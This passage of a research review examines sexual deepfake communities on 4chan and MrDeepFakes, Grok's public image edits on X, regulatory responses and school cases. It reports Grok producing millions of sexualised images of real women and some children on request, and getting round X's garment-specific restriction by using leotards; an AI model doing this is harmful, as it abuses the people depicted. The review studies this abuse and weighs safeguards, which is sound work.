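4chan shows every user as "Anonymous" unless they type a name. Cui and colleagues defined an active provider as someone who used a name and posted at least five fakes during the 41 days. The 61 people who qualified posted 4,981 fakes, or 20.66% of the total. The most prolific posted 780. The top ten posted about 65% of the group's fakes, or 13.5% of all the fakes on the board.

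The other 79% came from people who gave no name or posted too few fakes to qualify. Nobody can tell whether those people numbered a few dozen or several thousand. Cui and colleagues may be right that the board depends on a small core, but the figures show this only for the 21% that came from named posters who qualified.

Active providers had opened all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests across the board peaked when the most prolific provider opened a new thread. Cui and colleagues think that a visible provider encourages people to ask. Requesters might instead wait for a provider they know and then ask for something they already wanted. Removing the provider would prevent requests if the first explanation is right, but would only delay or divert them if requesters were already waiting.

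Some providers also set rules for requests. One invited each user to post a single picture, choose one of three sexual video effects, and wait for the result before asking again. Six of the ten most prolific providers opened threads with such rules. One accepted only Asian women who were not celebrities or social media personalities, and another preferred women who were "pretty" and "young".

The most revealing rules concerned the target's identity. One provider asked requesters for the woman's name and their relationship to her, and said that giving more information would improve their chances of being chosen, adding "im sentimental like that". Since a fake nude can be made from a photograph without knowing the woman's name, the provider must have wanted the information for its own sake, perhaps because a fake of someone's colleague or cousin is more exciting than a fake of a stranger. Cui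 and colleagues add that the demand connects the image to a real identity and draws the requester further into the abuse.

These rules also make requesters' motives harder to infer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that requesters volunteered the target's name and their relationship to her, which looks like boasting or a wish to expose her. On a board where providers favour requests with a story, some requesters may include one only to get their request chosen.

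Some providers also put contact details in their usernames or posts and appear to use their free fakes as samples for paid work. Cui and colleagues don't say how many do this, so it is unclear how much of the apparently unpaid work is advertising.

### Praise and attention among anonymous users

Medeiros and colleagues trained software to label what each comment did. A comment could have several labels or none.

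| What the comment did | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Shared generated pictures or video | 111,470 | 39.5% |
| Joined in general discussion | 101,958 | 36.1% |
| Praised something | 21,662 | 7.7% |
| Asked for a picture | 17,702 | 6.3% |
| Asked for tools or guides | 4,975 | 1.8% |
| Criticised something | 3,754 | 1.3% |
| Shared tools or guides | 1,241 | 0.4% |

The software made a fair number of mistakes, mostly by failing to apply labels, so these figures are rough minimums. Even so, they show a sociable place, where talk was nearly as common as sharing and praise outnumbered criticism by almost six to one.

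Individual sharers, though, received little praise. There was about one comment of praise for every five that shared something, and 43% of the comments that shared pictures got no response. Anyone who wanted a lasting reputation could have adopted a name, but 94.5% of the comments by people sharing or supplying fakes came from users who hadn't. A wish to become known can't explain most of the sharing on this thread. People may have wanted brief approval, enjoyed the thought of others looking, or wanted to keep up a supply of pictures that they also used.

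Reputation matters more to the few who use names. The thread had 391 named users, who wrote about 4% of the comments. Ten of them wrote two thirds of these comments and received about 2.7 responses per comment, compared with just under one for picture-sharing comments in general. One user received 44% of the responses to the ten. The ten were regulars who talked a lot as well as making fakes, and only 37% of their comments shared generated pictures.

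Oehmig found more open flattery in her sample of 4chan posts. Users called providers "Boss" and "Master", addressed each other as brothers, and referred to a "wizard" or "wiz" 777 times. Some offered "praise and adoration" in return for a fake. She selected posts with keywords such as "nudify", so the sample doesn't represent 4chan as a whole.

Requesters who promise praise in advance may not admire the provider. "Wizard" is also the board's ordinary word for a provider, so "please, wizard" may not express any special respect. The provider can still enjoy the praise. The earlier model's categories of regard and payment are hard to separate here because requesters offer praise in exchange for the provider's work.

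Users' reactions give some support to the idea that they respect skill. On the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, about 90% of reactions to shared add-on models were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for nudify tools were negative. The regulars preferred tools that take some effort to use. Signalling theory also predicts that praise for simple undressing will fade as it becomes easy, but Oehmig's requesters were still calling providers wizards in early 2026. Either the admiration is slow to fade or much of it was always just politeness.

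Running a thread also gives a provider power over other users, who have to follow the rules and hope to be picked. That power ends with the thread, but the provider doesn't need a lasting reputation to have it.

### MrDeepFakes, where reputations lasted

MrDeepFakes was a site for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, with a forum where members had permanent accounts. It opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit banned the original deepfake community, and closed in May 2025. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines the effects of the closure.

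In its early years, MrDeepFakes was mainly a place to get technical help. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) found in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* that help with software and technique accounted for 60% of replies up to August 2021, and requests for 11%. One member who made pornographic fakes claimed to be "just in it for the tech and learning". But requests for paid work were growing. The Reddit community had received about seven requests a month for paid deepfakes, while MrDeepFakes had 70 threads of paid requests in August 2021.

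Members also argued about ethics, which observers rarely saw in Telegram groups. A vocal group said making pornography of someone without consent was wrong. Others replied that a video isn't violence, that deepfakes were a new art form, or that people had pasted faces onto other bodies for decades. Those who objected still used the site. Timmerman and colleagues think many saw no alternative because they expected every other deepfake community to be banned.

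Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, studied MrDeepFakes in late 2023, when it had about 43,000 videos and 611,000 member profiles. Over 95% of the videos came from 657 users. Members could become "verified" creators if they had an account at least 30 days old, three videos on the site, no warnings, and evidence that they had made the videos themselves. Verified creators got a badge, more prominent videos and permission to earn money. Fewer than 500 members had qualified.

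Makers could therefore earn money from their status on MrDeepFakes. A quarter of the video descriptions invited viewers to make contact, so an apparent gift to the community might also be an advertisement. The average price for a commissioned video was $87.50. Moderators told buyers to distrust offers below $50, and one complained of a cheap rival's poor work. These skilled makers responded to easy tools by presenting their own work as better, as signalling theory predicts, but they also had a commercial reason to do so.

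Han and colleagues read 263 paid requests closely. In 24%, the buyer explicitly mentioned sexual pleasure. Some buyers wanted to degrade the target. One said the woman had "a huge ego" and that a fake might humble her. In 7%, the buyer argued that the video would benefit the community, which the researchers regard as a motive that earlier work on online abuse had missed. It might be a motive, but these buyers were also trying to persuade someone to take the job, and saying that the video would be popular could help them do that.

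Some sellers with good reputations were willing to break the site's rules. The site banned requests for fakes of people who weren't famous, but verified sellers offered to help one buyer who wanted a fake of a girl he "liked" and another who wanted one of a partner and later posted a glowing review.

Requests can be less explicit on sites where users have accounts. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined paid requests on a mainstream model-sharing site and found 321 for depictions of real people, including 289 for depictions of women. Only 24 were for sexual content. Users may have been more careful because the site could suspend their accounts, or some may have wanted a likeness they could use to make sexual images themselves.

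### How far lack of skill explains the exchange

Cui and colleagues assumed, but could not test, that requesters generally lack the skill to make fakes. Two findings fit this assumption. On the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, requests for pictures outnumbered requests for tools or guides by more than three to one, so most requesters wanted someone else to do the work. Named users, who tend to be regulars, wrote 4% of the comments but under 1% of the celebrity requests, perhaps because they could make their own fakes or thought asking was beneath them.

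Lack of skill explains the paid trade on MrDeepFakes well, since making a convincing face-swapped video required expensive hardware and long practice. Over 90% of buyers made only one public request, behaving more like customers than people looking for company, although some may have kept dealing privately with a seller they liked. Lack of skill also explains many of the video requests on 4chan well, because video remains harder to make at home than still images.

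Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for plain undressing requests. A man who posts a colleague's photograph on the board has about a one in five chance of a public answer, whereas a nudify tool would give him a picture almost immediately for a few cents. He might not want to enter his card details, and asking on the board is free. But people also ask in public where no skill is needed. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) identified 1,469 requests to X's chatbot about someone else.

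Cui and colleagues found 24,105 fakes on the board and matched 3,814 requests to a fake. Answers made up 16% of the fakes if each answered request produced one, and 47% if each produced three. Missed matches would raise the proportion, and coincidental matches would lower it. Even so, it seems likely that at least half of the fakes came from people who posted them unprompted, and requesters' lack of skill can't explain why those people shared.

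### From talking to making

Some people who start by requesting fakes or talking with other users later make fakes themselves. Medeiros and colleagues could trace this only for the 391 named users, 172 of whom shared fakes. Of those 172, 101 were already sharing fakes when they first appeared in the data. The other 71 began with something else, usually conversation, and 40 of them exchanged comments with an educator, a user who taught others, before first sharing a fake. In one typical case, a user asked for a guide, received a link, thanked the sender, and later posted a first picture.

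The count of 40 is hard to interpret without a comparison group, and the study doesn't report how many of the 219 named users who never shared a fake had also been in contact with an educator. If the proportion was about the same, contact would not predict sharing. If it was far lower, contact and sharing would be associated, but this wouldn't show that contact led to sharing, because people who have already decided to make fakes are also the most likely to ask for help. Some of the 71 may have been making them for months somewhere else.

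The other 31 started without any visible contact. They could have taught themselves, because users linked to the same guides at the top of each new copy of the thread.

Newcomers can expect help. Seventeen of the 61 active providers in Cui and colleagues' study gave technical advice in their threads. On MrDeepFakes, members who had joined in the previous 45 days asked nearly 40% of questions, and 81% of all questions got a reply, typically within three and a half hours. Teaching also attracts attention. On the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 66% of comments that shared tools or guides got a response, compared with 57% of those that shared pictures and 42% of those that requested pictures. People who enjoy being useful therefore have a reason to teach even if they care little about the images.

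### Acting against providers, teachers and requests

Cui and colleagues want platforms to moderate requests, technical guides, links to models and active providers, as well as the images. Medeiros and colleagues would go further and extend legal liability to requesters and educators, since the main US federal law covers people who publish sexual deepfakes and the platforms that host them. England and Wales have already made requesting an offence.

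If nobody had replaced them, the board would have lost 13.5% of its fakes without its ten most prolific providers, and 21% without all 61 prolific providers. The loss could be larger if their threads create demand, or close to zero if other people replaced them. Banning them is also difficult, because a banned provider who finds a way back can post as "Anonymous" and lose only a name, which would hurt someone who shares for recognition but not someone who shares for other reasons. Bans should work better on sites like MrDeepFakes, where a maker needed at least a month and several videos to regain a badge.

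They also depend on the platform's cooperation. Users told each other that 4chan's moderators had banned people for reporting a well-known provider, and Oehmig notes that 4chan appears to have no legal representative in the European Union. Police may have more success, because providers who sell their work have to publish contact details and receive payments, and 4chan records users' IP addresses. Some providers may already have broken laws on child abuse material. Each of the ten most prominent named users on the thread had posted at least one comment that the researchers' software flagged as sexualising a minor, though most of the flagged comments referred to adult celebrities in underage scenarios or to people around 18.

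Removing a request protects the target even if no provider would have answered it, because the post itself may contain her photograph, name and relationship to the man asking. Cui and colleagues' software recognised requests with 95% accuracy in a check of 200 posts, but the task was easier because a fifth of all posts on the board were requests and an ordinary photograph usually meant "undress her". On a general social network with a million posts, 100 of them requests, software that was wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of post would find 95 of the requests and flag about 50,000 innocent posts. Automatic removal is therefore realistic only where such requests are common or their wording is explicit.

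**Teachers.** Stopping educators would have prevented at most 40 of the 71 named users from becoming makers, and none if those 40 would have found a guide anyway. The guides themselves may be an easier target. Many of those that Medeiros and colleagues examined had disappeared by the time the team submitted its paper, whereas deleted add-on models often remain available elsewhere. A law against teaching would have to base liability on whether the teacher knew what the learner intended, because similar instructions can have different purposes. One of the two guides that Cui and colleagues found on the board, for example, was a general tutorial for a video model and had not been written for sexual deepfakes.

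These measures can also work against each other. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people whose requests go unanswered may learn to make fakes themselves or turn to nudify tools. If so, removing providers while leaving the guides in place would turn some requesters into makers, who don't need a provider's cooperation for each picture.

The threat of punishment may persuade some central figures to quit. When members of MrDeepFakes asked about a possible federal ban in 2024, a staff member replied that it would be a chance to "do something else with my life without feeling bad about quitting". This is one person's comment, but it suggests that providers can feel obliged to the people who praise their work, and that a law could give them a respectable excuse to stop.

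## Requests made in public to Grok on X

On 4chan, a requester depends on a provider taking an interest, and about four in five requests that target people who aren't famous get no public answer. On X, the provider could be xAI's chatbot, Grok, which has its own account. Users tag Grok in a reply, and it answers publicly in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that owns X, gave Grok the ability to edit images. A user could then tag it under a woman's photograph, ask for less clothing, and get a sexual deepfake of her directly below her own post.

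### Four steps in one reply

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology, lists the steps that publishing a sexual deepfake used to take:

1. Find a capable tool.
2. Get a photograph of the target and upload it.
3. Make the image in private.
4. Post it somewhere else.

Grok was part of X, and the photograph was either already on the platform or attached to the request. Grok's reply was a public post.

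Merging the last two steps matters most for explaining why people share. People using a nudify tool can look at the image before deciding whether to show it to anyone, but those who asked Grok's public account couldn't see the image without publishing it. A curious user who would have kept the image to himself with a private tool would publish it through Grok if he wanted to see it more than he minded the embarrassment or risk of sharing it. Some of the public images on X probably came from such users, whom a survey about older tools would have counted as people who make images but never share them.

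Grok also did the work for which providers are usually praised. A one-line request takes little skill, so users could gain regard only by being funny or by daring to make the request in front of the target.

### From the December launch to X's restrictions

Grok's image-editing feature became a craze on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Musk shared two Grok-made pictures that day, one of himself in a bikini and one of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. The feature already existed, so the jump probably came more from publicity than from any new ability, although news coverage must also have brought people in.

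X at first put the responsibility on users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. By 6 January, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) was reporting criticism from governments around the world.

X then restricted the tool twice, first on 8 January (9 January according to some outlets), when it limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could too. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reproduces a statement in which Britain's technology secretary,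 Liz Kendall, called it an insult to allow the practice "if you're willing to pay for it".

The second restriction came on 14 January, when X said that Grok's account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that this applied to all users, paying or not, in every country. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which in late January still let people make sexual content in private.

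### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. In February and March, Ofcom staff tested X and Grok from accounts it controlled.

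The case is still open. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. By then, X had fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography. Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional notice, in which it would tell X that it had reasonable grounds to find a breach. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

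The European Union has moved no faster. On 26 January, the European Commission said it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed the case in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Very large platforms must assess such risks every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

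Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that the Grok deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

The episode also contributed to new law. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Enforcement depends on national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for it.

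### Where the figure of three million comes from

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of an AI tool it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, a count given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives

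12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The sample is large enough that sampling error alone would change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures, so sampling error could put it between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The Center's definition of "sexualised" is a bigger source of doubt. It covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. The Center did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. Its total therefore includes invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves, and Musk's own bikini picture would count. The number of sexual deepfakes must be lower than three million, but nobody can tell from these data how much lower.

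Other researchers counted different things. Computer Weekly reports an early count by AI Forensics. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify each image as sexual or not.

| Who counted | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% of images, or 1.8 million when scaled up |
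| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images, or 3 million when scaled up |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Requests for a sexual image of a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of conversations in which Grok made an image |

Much of the difference between the last two rows (65% and 3%) comes from the narrower definition, so the two figures don't show how much X's restrictions reduced the abuse, although the restrictions probably did reduce it.

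### What Grok still produced in February and March

X refused the Delft team's request for research data, so the team used ten accounts of its own to read Grok's public replies at random times of day. The team collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

An open-weight AI model then flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had asked for a sexual deepfake and Grok had complied. One researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those, the rate is 2.94%.

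The true rate may be higher. To test the model, three researchers labelled 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not. Fontana and colleagues report that it found over 98% of the real cases, which appears to mean it missed one. That percentage may be too high for the full dataset, because unflagged conversations made up 95% of the data but only half the test. If 1 in 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations was really a sexual deepfake, the model missed about 470 and the rate is about 4%. An estimate based on one miss is very uncertain, and the number missed could be close to zero or well over a thousand.

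Users mostly asked for changes to a real photograph. About 60% of the confirmed conversations involved making clothes more revealing, 54% a sexualised outfit, and 42% removing clothing or adding nudity. A fifth involved a new pose or camera angle, and a tenth involved enlarging part of the body. Three quarters of the conversations fell into at least two of these categories.

Most conversations (86%) had a single target, and 80.9% of all targets were feminine-presenting. The gender figure is reliable, since the model's labels matched those of human reviewers 99.5% of the time. The model also classed 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but these figures are much less reliable because it classified only about 52% of the people in the test correctly. The researchers consider 22.7% a conservative figure because some private people were placed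 in other categories. However, some people who weren't private may also have been classed as private, and the human reviewers often disagreed about who counted.

Even so, the mix of targets looks different from that on the 4chan board, where about three quarters of requests were for people who weren't famous. Public figures post many pictures on X, and their posts reach the most users, so they are the easiest targets for requests. A man who wants a fake of a colleague may also prefer a site where his request doesn't appear under his own account.

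### Clues to motive

We can't tell from these counts why people asked, but some requests are hard to explain except by a wish to degrade. Indicator reports that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom a US immigration agent had just killed, and a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. Grok also responded to requests for scenes that evoked physical assault. According to Futurism, the swastika pictures were part of a small trend that began around 7 January, and many also showed women giving Roman salutes. Users who copied one another were probably performing for each other as well as attacking the women.

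Other requests look like jokes. The trend spread after Musk made fun of himself, and TechSpot quotes a post joking about how ordinary it had become to ask Grok to put a man in a bikini. About 19% of the targets in the later study were masculine-presenting, and Donald Trump and Musk were among the most frequent. Sexual gratification may also explain many of the requests about exposure and pose. At least one user came back to complain about a result and ask for a different position, which suggests that he cared about the picture itself.

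On 5 January a woman replied to a sexualised image of herself, "Immediately delete this". Requests made under women's own posts put the fakes where the women were likely to see them. A harasser would want this, but a user might also ask there simply because he found the photograph there. Fontana and colleagues don't report how many requests were made under the target's own post. Intent to harass would be clearer if a user took a woman's picture from somewhere else and brought it into a thread she was reading.

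The evidence for pile-ons is even weaker. The theory of networked harassment predicts bursts of abuse against one person. In the Delft data, the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, and the two most frequent named targets appeared in only 28 conversations each. This is some evidence against a few large campaigns. But if 50 people attacked one woman in an afternoon, a random sample might include only one or two of those conversations, and daily totals for the whole platform would barely change.

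Little is known about how onlookers responded. The Delft study did not measure resharing, and the early counts covered only the images. According to Conger and colleagues, X's head of product said on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, but he didn't mention Grok's images. People who came to object, or to follow other news, would also have raised engagement. Without data on likes, replies and reposts for individual fakes, researchers can't tell whether the users who posted them got the laughs or approval they may have wanted.

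In late January, people could make sexual images privately in Grok's app. If that was still true in February and March, those who kept asking the public account could have avoided being seen, which suggests that some of them wanted an audience. Others may have asked publicly out of habit, or because replying under a photograph is easier than saving it and opening another program. The public requests therefore show that these users were willing to be seen, but perhaps only some of them wanted to be.

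### Safeguards for a chatbot inside a social network

If Grok refuses to edit a picture of a real person, it does not make the abusive image, whatever the user's motive. A determined harasser can still turn to other tools, some of which are advertised on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

We can't tell from the Delft data how well X's rule of 14 January worked, because they include only conversations in which Grok made an image. Without a count of refusals, we don't know whether the 1,526 successes came from 2,000 attempts or 200,000. The leotards do show a weakness in rules that name particular garments. A rule against any edit that sexualises or degrades a real person would be harder to apply but would cover more of the harm. Refusing to edit any image of a real person would be simplest, but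 it would also block harmless uses such as restoring a portrait of a grandparent.

Fontana and colleagues argue that a platform should check the original picture, any other attached images, the earlier requests and the result together before anything appears in public. A request to change an outfit or a pose can look innocent if the system doesn't check whose picture it is and what the user asked for a moment earlier.

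Their figures suggest that checking images before publication would block few other image conversations. Their model flagged all 1,526 confirmed cases and about 2.3% of the remaining image conversations (1,117 of 48,515), and some of those 1,117 were probably borderline. Users would adapt, so a real system would do worse over time. Checking before publication also avoids relying on removal, which was slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X.

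X could also take users' history into account. Of the 839 people behind the 1,526 confirmed cases, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for a fifth. If X had stopped each user from making images after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented up to 687 cases (45%), provided that nobody opened a new account. This would do little about the 669 people who appeared only once, some of whom may have been joking or curious.

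Requiring a subscription to use the tool creates a small obstacle that should deter people with weak motives, and it links each user to a payment. The fall in images after 8 January fits a deterrent effect. The requirement does little to stop people who already subscribe. If X enforced its limit, everyone in the Delft sample was a paying customer, and 839 of them still obtained sexual deepfakes in public. Charging also lets the platform earn money from the abuse. An audit by Lefkowitz, cited by Fontana and colleagues, reached the same judgement after examining 43 incidents.

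**Keeping the output private.** If Grok sent edited images only to the person who asked, users would again have to decide whether to share them. The curious user in the example above would keep his, and the target would not find it under her post. Someone making a joke would have to save the image and post it himself. That small extra step would give him a moment to reconsider, but it would do little to deter a harasser.

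Private output protects the user as well as the target, though, because outsiders can't see the abuse. They could count the images on X only because Grok posted them in public. Abuse in private can also be worse. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, Indicator reports. Regulation of private output may also be weaker. The law firm Katten explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI images that users share on a social network, but exempts some chatbots that interact with only one user at a time. The exemption doesn't apply to chatbots that can generate pornography. Private output is therefore useful alongside refusals, but it is a poor substitute for them.

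**Letting people bar edits.** The woman who demanded a deletion also wrote, "I didn't give you my permission". A platform could let users refuse permission in advance by blocking the chatbot from editing any photograph they post. This would prevent the easiest form of the abuse, a request typed under the target's own picture, and might stop someone who is joking or acting on impulse. It would not stop a user who saved the photograph and attached it to a new request, or help people without an X account.

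A ban on edits that applies until the owner lifts it would protect even people who never open the settings menu. If edits are allowed until someone objects, most people will learn of the setting only after somebody has used their picture. To cover copied photographs, X would have to recognise the faces of people who had opted out of edits. Some targets might accept that, but they would have to trust X with a record of their faces.

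## Reported cases in schools and in harassment campaigns

Researchers who counted Grok's public replies could see users ask for a fake and get one, but not what happened to it afterwards. Court records and news reports can show who made a particular fake, who saw it, and which school, platform or police force had to respond, but they are a poor guide to how common such cases are.

### How many cases the press has found

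Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* maps 88 school-related incidents in 28 countries in which someone used AI to "undress" girls and young women. Indicator and Wired built the map from news articles, which mention more than 640 affected children. The real total must be higher, because many of the articles give no number. A single incident can involve several schools. In 2025, for example, Calgary police charged a 17-year-old over images of girls from several high schools, according to CP24's *Calgary teen charged after allegedly creating AI-generated sexual content* (2025).

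Surveys suggest that reporters hear about very few cases. Indicator cites a UNICEF estimate that sexual deepfakes have victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries, about 1,900 times the number on the map, though that estimate isn't limited to schools. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Exploitation* cites a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which 15% of students in US schools had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during 2023–24. If everyone at the affected schools had heard about it, about one student in seven would attend such a school. The proportion would be higher if only some had heard, although some students may have heard false rumours.

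The cases that reach the press tend to have many targets, a police investigation or parents willing to talk to reporters. A fake that two friends keep to themselves is rarely discovered, and a man whose friends put his face on a naked body for a joke is unlikely to call a newspaper. News reports therefore probably make widely shared fakes and police action seem more common than they are. Juvenile courts usually sit in private, so the public seldom learns what reasons young defendants gave.

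The main cases below differ in who saw the fake first and in how much anyone has proved. A charge is only an accusation.

| Case | First known audience | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | The two boys who made the images | Both admitted the offences in juvenile court |
| Almendralejo, Spain | Two WhatsApp groups | A juvenile court found 15 boys responsible |
| Tarran Frost, Australia | Passengers on a school bus | The school never established who did it |
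| Winnipeg, Canada | The teacher in the images | One teenager charged |
| Taylor Swift | Users of a 4chan community | Researchers traced the images to a forum, not to individuals |
| Pikesville, Maryland | Two teachers, by email | One man convicted without admitting guilt |

### Two boys with an audience of one

In 2023 and 2024, two 14-year-old boys at a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, made about 350 sexual deepfakes. At least 59 girls appeared in them, according to The Star's *Teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes of classmates* (2026). The boys took the girls' faces from yearbooks, social media and video chats. Prosecutors said the boys shared the images with each other on Discord, a messaging platform. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026) reports that other students saw an image only because a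 boy sent it to them by accident in November 2023.

The boys may have enjoyed collecting and swapping the images, like the young man in O'Rourke and Haslop's study who compared nudes to trading cards. Having a friend who did the same may also have made it feel normal. Sexual gratification is another possible motive, and swapping would have given each boy twice as many pictures. A grudge against one girl can't explain images of 59 girls, and public humiliation doesn't seem to have been the aim, since the wider sharing was a mistake.

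The boys have not said which of these is right. They declined several chances to speak at their hearing in March 2026, and the judge noted that neither had apologised. "I will never understand why they did this," one girl told him. Their silence doesn't point to any particular motive, because anything they said might have helped a civil claim that a lawyer for some of the girls was preparing. Another girl accused one of the boys of showing "fake empathy" when classmates confided in him, before they knew he had helped to make the images.

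The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* lists the outcome as six months' probation, 60 hours of community service and $12,000 towards the victims' counselling. The judge said adults would probably have gone to prison.

Edmonton police describe a similar pair. CTV News' *2 teen boys accused of using AI to make sexual photos* reports that police charged two 14-year-olds on 1 June 2026 over images of classmates, possibly more than ten of them. The evidence so far suggests the boys shared the images only with each other. If police are right, an audience of one friend was enough in both cases. A platform that looks for fakes by monitoring viral posts would have missed these images.

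### Fifteen boys and two WhatsApp groups

In August or September 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, made fake nudes of 20 girls aged 11 to 15 and shared them in two WhatsApp groups. A juvenile court found 15 boys responsible in June 2024. One girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing, according to press reports cited in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025). A mother told Reuters that girls "were afraid to tell and be blamed for it", as reported in Irish Legal News' *Spain*.

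WhatsApp normally showed group members each other's phone numbers, so these boys probably knew who else was in the group, unlike many members of South Korea's school rooms on Telegram. Sharing among friends fits the theory of homosocial bonding, but without the messages nobody can tell whether the boys were competing, joking or afraid to object.

The court did not establish the boys' motives, because they accepted the verdict by agreement and no trial explored their reasons. The judge found that the sharing had humiliated and distressed the girls, but this finding concerns its effect rather than the boys' motives. She gave each boy a year's supervised probation with education on sex, relationships, equality and the responsible use of technology. That suggests she thought their attitudes needed to change, but similar lessons might suit both a boy who wanted to degrade a girl and one who only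 wanted to fit in.

A bill that went to Spain's parliament in 2025 would make spreading sexual deepfakes a specific offence, but only if the person intended to violate the target's moral integrity. Sánchez Benítez thinks the offence is unnecessary because courts can already punish such sharing as degrading treatment. The intent requirement could also help a boy who persuades a judge that he was only joking.

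Data protection law avoids this problem because a person's face is personal data regardless of the sharer's motive. Spain's data protection agency later fined one of the Almendralejo boys €2,000 and reduced the fine to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily.

### A crude edit on a school bus

*Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus* (Ciccarelli, 2026) describes how someone sent a fake nude of Tarran Frost, a 16-year-old student in the Australian state of Victoria, to phones across a school bus. The makers had taken a bikini picture from her Instagram account, edited out the clothes with a basic tool, added censor marks and misspelled her name. When Frost found a copy, she was briefly relieved: "No one's ever going to believe that."

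Her classmates acted as though the picture was real. One boy told her, "It's so unfortunate when your nudes get leaked." Some may have been fooled, but pretending to believe the picture was an equally effective way to torment her. Sexual rumours and prank calls continued until she finished school, and she developed stress eczema and saw a psychologist. The calls had started before the picture, so it worsened a campaign that was already under way.

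Frost's picture was clearly fake and still did lasting damage, which contradicts Idris's claim to Flynn and colleagues that obvious jokes are harmless. Her classmates would have learned little from a label identifying the image as artificial, because they could already see that it was fake.

The sender used AirDrop, which passes files directly between nearby Apple devices, so the fake reached people who knew Frost and left no post for a platform to take down. The school could not trace it, and staff kept asking Frost whether she knew who was responsible. Her reaction was, "No, that's your job." She also said that her school's phone ban had done nothing to prevent the abuse.

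Frost suspects a group of boys. She calls bullying a "pack mentality" and doubts that anyone would have thought the picture was a good idea without encouragement. Her account supports peer support theory, but she was the target and is guessing at the motives of people who have never explained them.

### Images sent to a teacher

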